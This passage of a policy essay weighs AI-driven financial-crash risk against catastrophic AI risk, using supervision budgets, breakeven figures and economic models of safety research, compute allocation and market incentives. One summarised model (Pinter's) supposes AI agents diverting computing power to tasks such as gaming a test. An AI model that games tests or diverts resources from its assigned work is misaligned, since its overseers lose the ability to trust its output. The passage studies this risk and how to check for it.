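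Supervisors also have to watch every kind of bank risk, from mortgages to fraud, and much AI debt sits with private lenders that they don't supervise. Tracking AI loans may therefore be neglected even though financial supervision as a whole isn't. Financial supervision is also losing staff. Gentry (2025), in *Proposed 2026 FDIC Operating Budget*, proposed 227 fewer risk examiners than in the original 2025 budget, a 13% cut, partly because there are fewer banks to examine. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that the Federal Reserve plans to shrink its supervision division to about 350 people.

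In AI safety, by contrast, funding is set to grow faster than staff. The field grew from about 400 workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or 40% a year, while its grants are set to more than triple in a single year. If staff numbers keep growing at the old rate, grant money per worker will more than double. A skilled person who joins the field may then add more than a donor who pays that person's salary.

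Suppose a government has an extra $1 billion. At $10 million per life, spending it on AI safety breaks even for the United States if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by one in 3.4 million. If that chance is 1%, that means removing one part in 34,000 of the risk. Spending it on supervision breaks even if it cuts a 30% chance of a $200 billion crash by half a percentage point, or one part in 60. AI safety spending could therefore remove a share of its risk more than 500 times smaller and still do as much good.

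But if the chance of extinction is one in a million, the $1 billion would have to remove 29% of that risk, so supervision would almost certainly be the better choice.

### Tools that work before and after

Some tools against a crash have to be in place before it starts. A stress test estimates whether a bank could survive a specified disaster, such as a 50% fall in AI shares combined with defaults on data-centre loans. If it couldn't, its supervisor can require more capital from shareholders. Suppose a bank has lent $100, of which $92 came from depositors and $8 from shareholders. A $10 loss makes it insolvent. With $12 from shareholders, it would survive and could keep lending. Higher capital requirements make bank loans slightly more expensive, which may push AI borrowers towards private lenders.

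That makes disclosure by private lenders more useful. A bank might lend $1 billion to each of three investment funds and believe it has three separate borrowers. If all three funds have lent to data centres with the same tenant, the bank has made one large bet on that tenant, and neither the bank nor its supervisor can discover this without seeing the funds' loans. BIS's *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* (2026) calls for stronger financial stability measures beyond banks, and in it the BIS's general manager urges policymakers to "act now".

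Other tools work after a crash. Central banks can cut interest rates, though the full effect on spending may take more than a year. Unemployment insurance works faster. If a worker who earned $1,000 a week receives $450 in benefits, she can probably still pay the rent, and her landlord and local shops lose less income. Congress extended unemployment benefits after the recessions of 2007 and 2020 had begun. The BIS also expects public debt to limit such help next time, which makes prevention more valuable.

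Nearly all the tools against an AI catastrophe have to work before it happens. They include testing models before release, protecting them from theft and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Even the tools people would use during a disaster need early investment. A vaccine factory has to be built before a pandemic to help in its first months, and officials need to know which data centres a dangerous system is running in before they can shut it down.

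This is a reason to start early on catastrophic risk. But it applies to bank capital too, because few investors want to buy new shares in a bank during a panic.

### How productive does safety research have to be?

Jones could only guess how tractable AI safety is. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a regulator who has to set rules without knowing this. The regulator promises to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling and to delay no stage of AI development by more than a year, since a longer delay could let a rival overtake the leading lab.

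In the model, a lab divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research, which makes AI more powerful. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of losing control along the way. Gan takes both figures, which are judgements rather than measurements, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

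The two promises conflict if safety research is too unproductive:

1. Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the danger nearly six times.
2. At the productivity Gan assumes, a lab that used all its computing power for safety would halve the danger every 2.9 months. It would need at least 17 months.
3. The lab has 30 months, consisting of the original 18 and the permitted delay of 12. If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can keep both promises.

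In Gan's main plan, the lab does only safety research in the first year. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat its original capability research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level.

| Plan | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Customer services lost over five years |
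|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | 75% | None |
| A year of safety research first | 69% of that | 8% | 13% |
| A year of safety research first | As assumed | 2% | 13% |
| Cheapest version, with 7.5 months first | As assumed | 8% | 4.1% |

The 13% figure understates the disruption under the main plan. Customers would receive nothing for 30 months, and the full service they get afterward brings down the five-year average loss. A real company with loans to repay could hardly survive 30 months without customers. Gan assumes that computing power would still double every six months, so someone else would have to pay for a 32-fold increase in that time. Without public money, the plan could cause an AI crash. In the version with the smallest loss, customers get service after the first 7.5 months, but they still lose about half of the first two years' services.

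Slowing down can also raise the risk of catastrophe. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that reserves most computing power for customers and safety research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer running dangerous systems without learning to control them. Making researchers use older models raises it by 16.8 points. A one-year pause at the start still lowers it by 4.7 points, because the early system is fairly safe and the lab later gets through the dangerous stages faster. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk. An early pause would help less, or even raise the risk, if catching up quickly were itself especially dangerous.

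Research that measures how much safety work reduces danger could therefore be unusually valuable. In Gan's scenario, a regulator can use the 4.1% plan if they can rule out safety work being less productive than assumed. If they can rule out only productivity below 69% of the assumed level, they have to use the 13% plan.

### Who should give up computing power?

A less drastic policy moves some computing power into safety research without stopping service to customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking that computing power from customers with taking it from capability research. The starting point is again 18 months at full speed, with 45% of computing power for customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety.

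Taking computing power from capability research for safety work delays the day when development finishes and that computing power becomes available to customers. If customers could then use more than about 63.5% of the total, the delay is a large loss, so the computing power for safety should come from customers' share from the start. If they could use less, the lab should also slow capability research. The answer also depends on how much the lab spends on research. In one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of spending on computing went to things other than paying customers. Gan finds that slowing capability research is the better choice at that level.

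If customers give up services worth about two months of the 18 and the lab uses most of the extra safety computing early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. A starting chance of 25% falls to 14%. Early work is better because it makes every later model safer and because customers lose less when the models are still weak. Both reductions come from roughly halving the underlying danger, so on the same assumptions a 1% risk would fall to about 0.5%.

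That would be excellent value for money at almost any plausible price per life. But the model assumes that safety research is productive, so it can't show that the research really is such good value.

### Will companies pay for safety themselves?

Companies have some commercial reasons to make AI safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that sells access to several competing businesses. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice. This damages the agency's reputation, so the agency will spend money on training the chatbot or pay the developer more for a safer model.

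In this model, competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer may spend too little, because its safety work benefits every agency but it can't collect the full value in fees. A minimum safety standard raises spending on safety, but a very strict one lowers profits and could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

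Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The developer's incentive would probably be weaker for those, because most victims of an engineered pandemic would not be the developer's customers and could not negotiate over its fees.

A charge on AI capacity is another way to make companies account for the harm they cause others. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) examines such a charge in a model where AI agents divert some computing power from useful work to tasks such as gaming a test. The more they divert, the greater the chance of a loss that hits the whole economy. Pinter works at the BIS, but the views in the paper are his own.

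In an economy with one industry, companies can build too much AI capacity because each ignores the risk it adds for everyone else. When they do, a small cut by all of them makes people better off. With two industries, the result can reverse. Suppose one makes software, the other makes devices, and consumers need both. More AI in the device industry makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Useful work in software then pays better, so the agents there divert less. In Pinter's numerical example, a small charge on AI capacity helps in one industry and does harm in the other.

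Extra spending on checking what AI agents do doesn't always help either. If every company checks more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which offsets some of the gain. Moving money from new capacity into checking can work better, because it reduces diversion without reducing useful output. These results describe what could happen, and Pinter got his illustrative figures for the one-industry economy by asking AI models for plausible values, so they aren't a suitable basis for setting a tax rate.

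### Policies that affect both risks

A policy that lowers both risks is useful even to people who disagree about which is worse.

| Policy | Risk or harm of a crash | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Backup payment systems and stronger bank security | Down | Down |
| Disclosure of AI developers' debts to lenders and safety regulators | Down | Probably down |
| Less spending on new AI capacity, more on checking AI agents | Down if companies borrow less | Down if the checks work |
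| Loan guarantees for data centres | Down at first, perhaps up later | Probably up |
| A moratorium on frontier training | Up | Down if safety work continues |
| More bank capital or unemployment insurance | Down | Little direct effect |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Little direct effect | Down |

Backup payment systems help because a cyberattack could cause both kinds of disaster. If developers disclosed their debts, lenders could see where losses might spread, and a safety regulator could see which developers were close to default and might be tempted to skip tests.

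Subsidies and moratoriums trade one risk for the other. A government that guarantees data-centre loans can keep builders out of bankruptcy, but it also helps fund computing power that could speed up dangerous research. If the guarantee encourages companies to borrow more, a later crash could be worse. A moratorium might prevent a dangerous model but could also set off a crash, especially if it came without warning.

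A policy that affects only one of the two risks can be the best one available. For example, screening DNA orders is cheap and could stop an attack that kills millions, even though it does nothing for workers who lose their jobs in a recession.

### What different people should do

A central banker should spend most of her time preparing for a crash, even if she thinks extinction is the greater danger. She can make banks list their AI-related loans and test whether they could survive a week without electronic payments, but she has no tools for making an AI model honest. She can probably do the most to prevent a catastrophe by protecting the financial system from AI-assisted cyberattacks.

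An AI regulator should put catastrophe first because its tools are better suited to preventing a catastrophe than a recession. It can demand tests, investigate incidents, and fund experiments that measure whether safety methods keep working as models improve, which Gan's regulator doesn't know. It should still find out whether a developer could keep paying its safety staff in a recession.

A legislator controls the budgets for both risks and doesn't have to choose between them. Restoring the FDIC's risk supervision division to its 2025 budget would cost about $110 million a year. If a crash would cost $200 billion, that spending would break even if it lowered the probability of a crash from 30% to about 29.95%. The legislator's scarcest resource may be time, since a committee can pass only a few major bills a year. She could begin with measures that lower both risks, and she could draft the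 terms of any AI rescue before lenders panic.

For a philanthropist who puts the chance of extinction at 1% or more, AI safety probably still offers the better return, provided there are good projects that lack money. Such projects are getting harder to find. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned share sales (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). If 5% of this went to AI safety, the field would get another $2 billion a year, more than all the grants expected in 2026.

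A donor whose money doesn't come from AI could look for work that donors with AI fortunes are badly placed to fund. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If more of the field's money comes from people who own AI shares, a watchdog with another source of income will be more useful, and safer in a crash. A commenter in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) reports that Claude estimated a 10% chance of a drastic fall in frontier labs' value or revenue within two years. The commenter would have guessed higher, but even at 10%, a group that depends on AI donors has good reason to keep a reserve.

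Someone saving for a pension can do almost nothing to reduce either risk through her investments, but she can limit how much she would lose in a crash. If she has $200,000 in an S&P 500 fund, nearly $80,000 of it is in the eight technology companies that Scherer counted. If those companies lost half their value, she would lose about $40,000 even if every other share held steady. If she had half her savings in short-term government bonds, she would lose about $20,000. The difference matters much more if she retires next year than if she has thirty years to wait.

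Fear of extinction is a poor reason for her to stop saving. Even if there were a 10% chance that everyone would die next year, she would still have a 90% chance of needing a pension. If she wants to reduce catastrophic risk, her vote, donations or choice of career will probably do more than her choice of fund.
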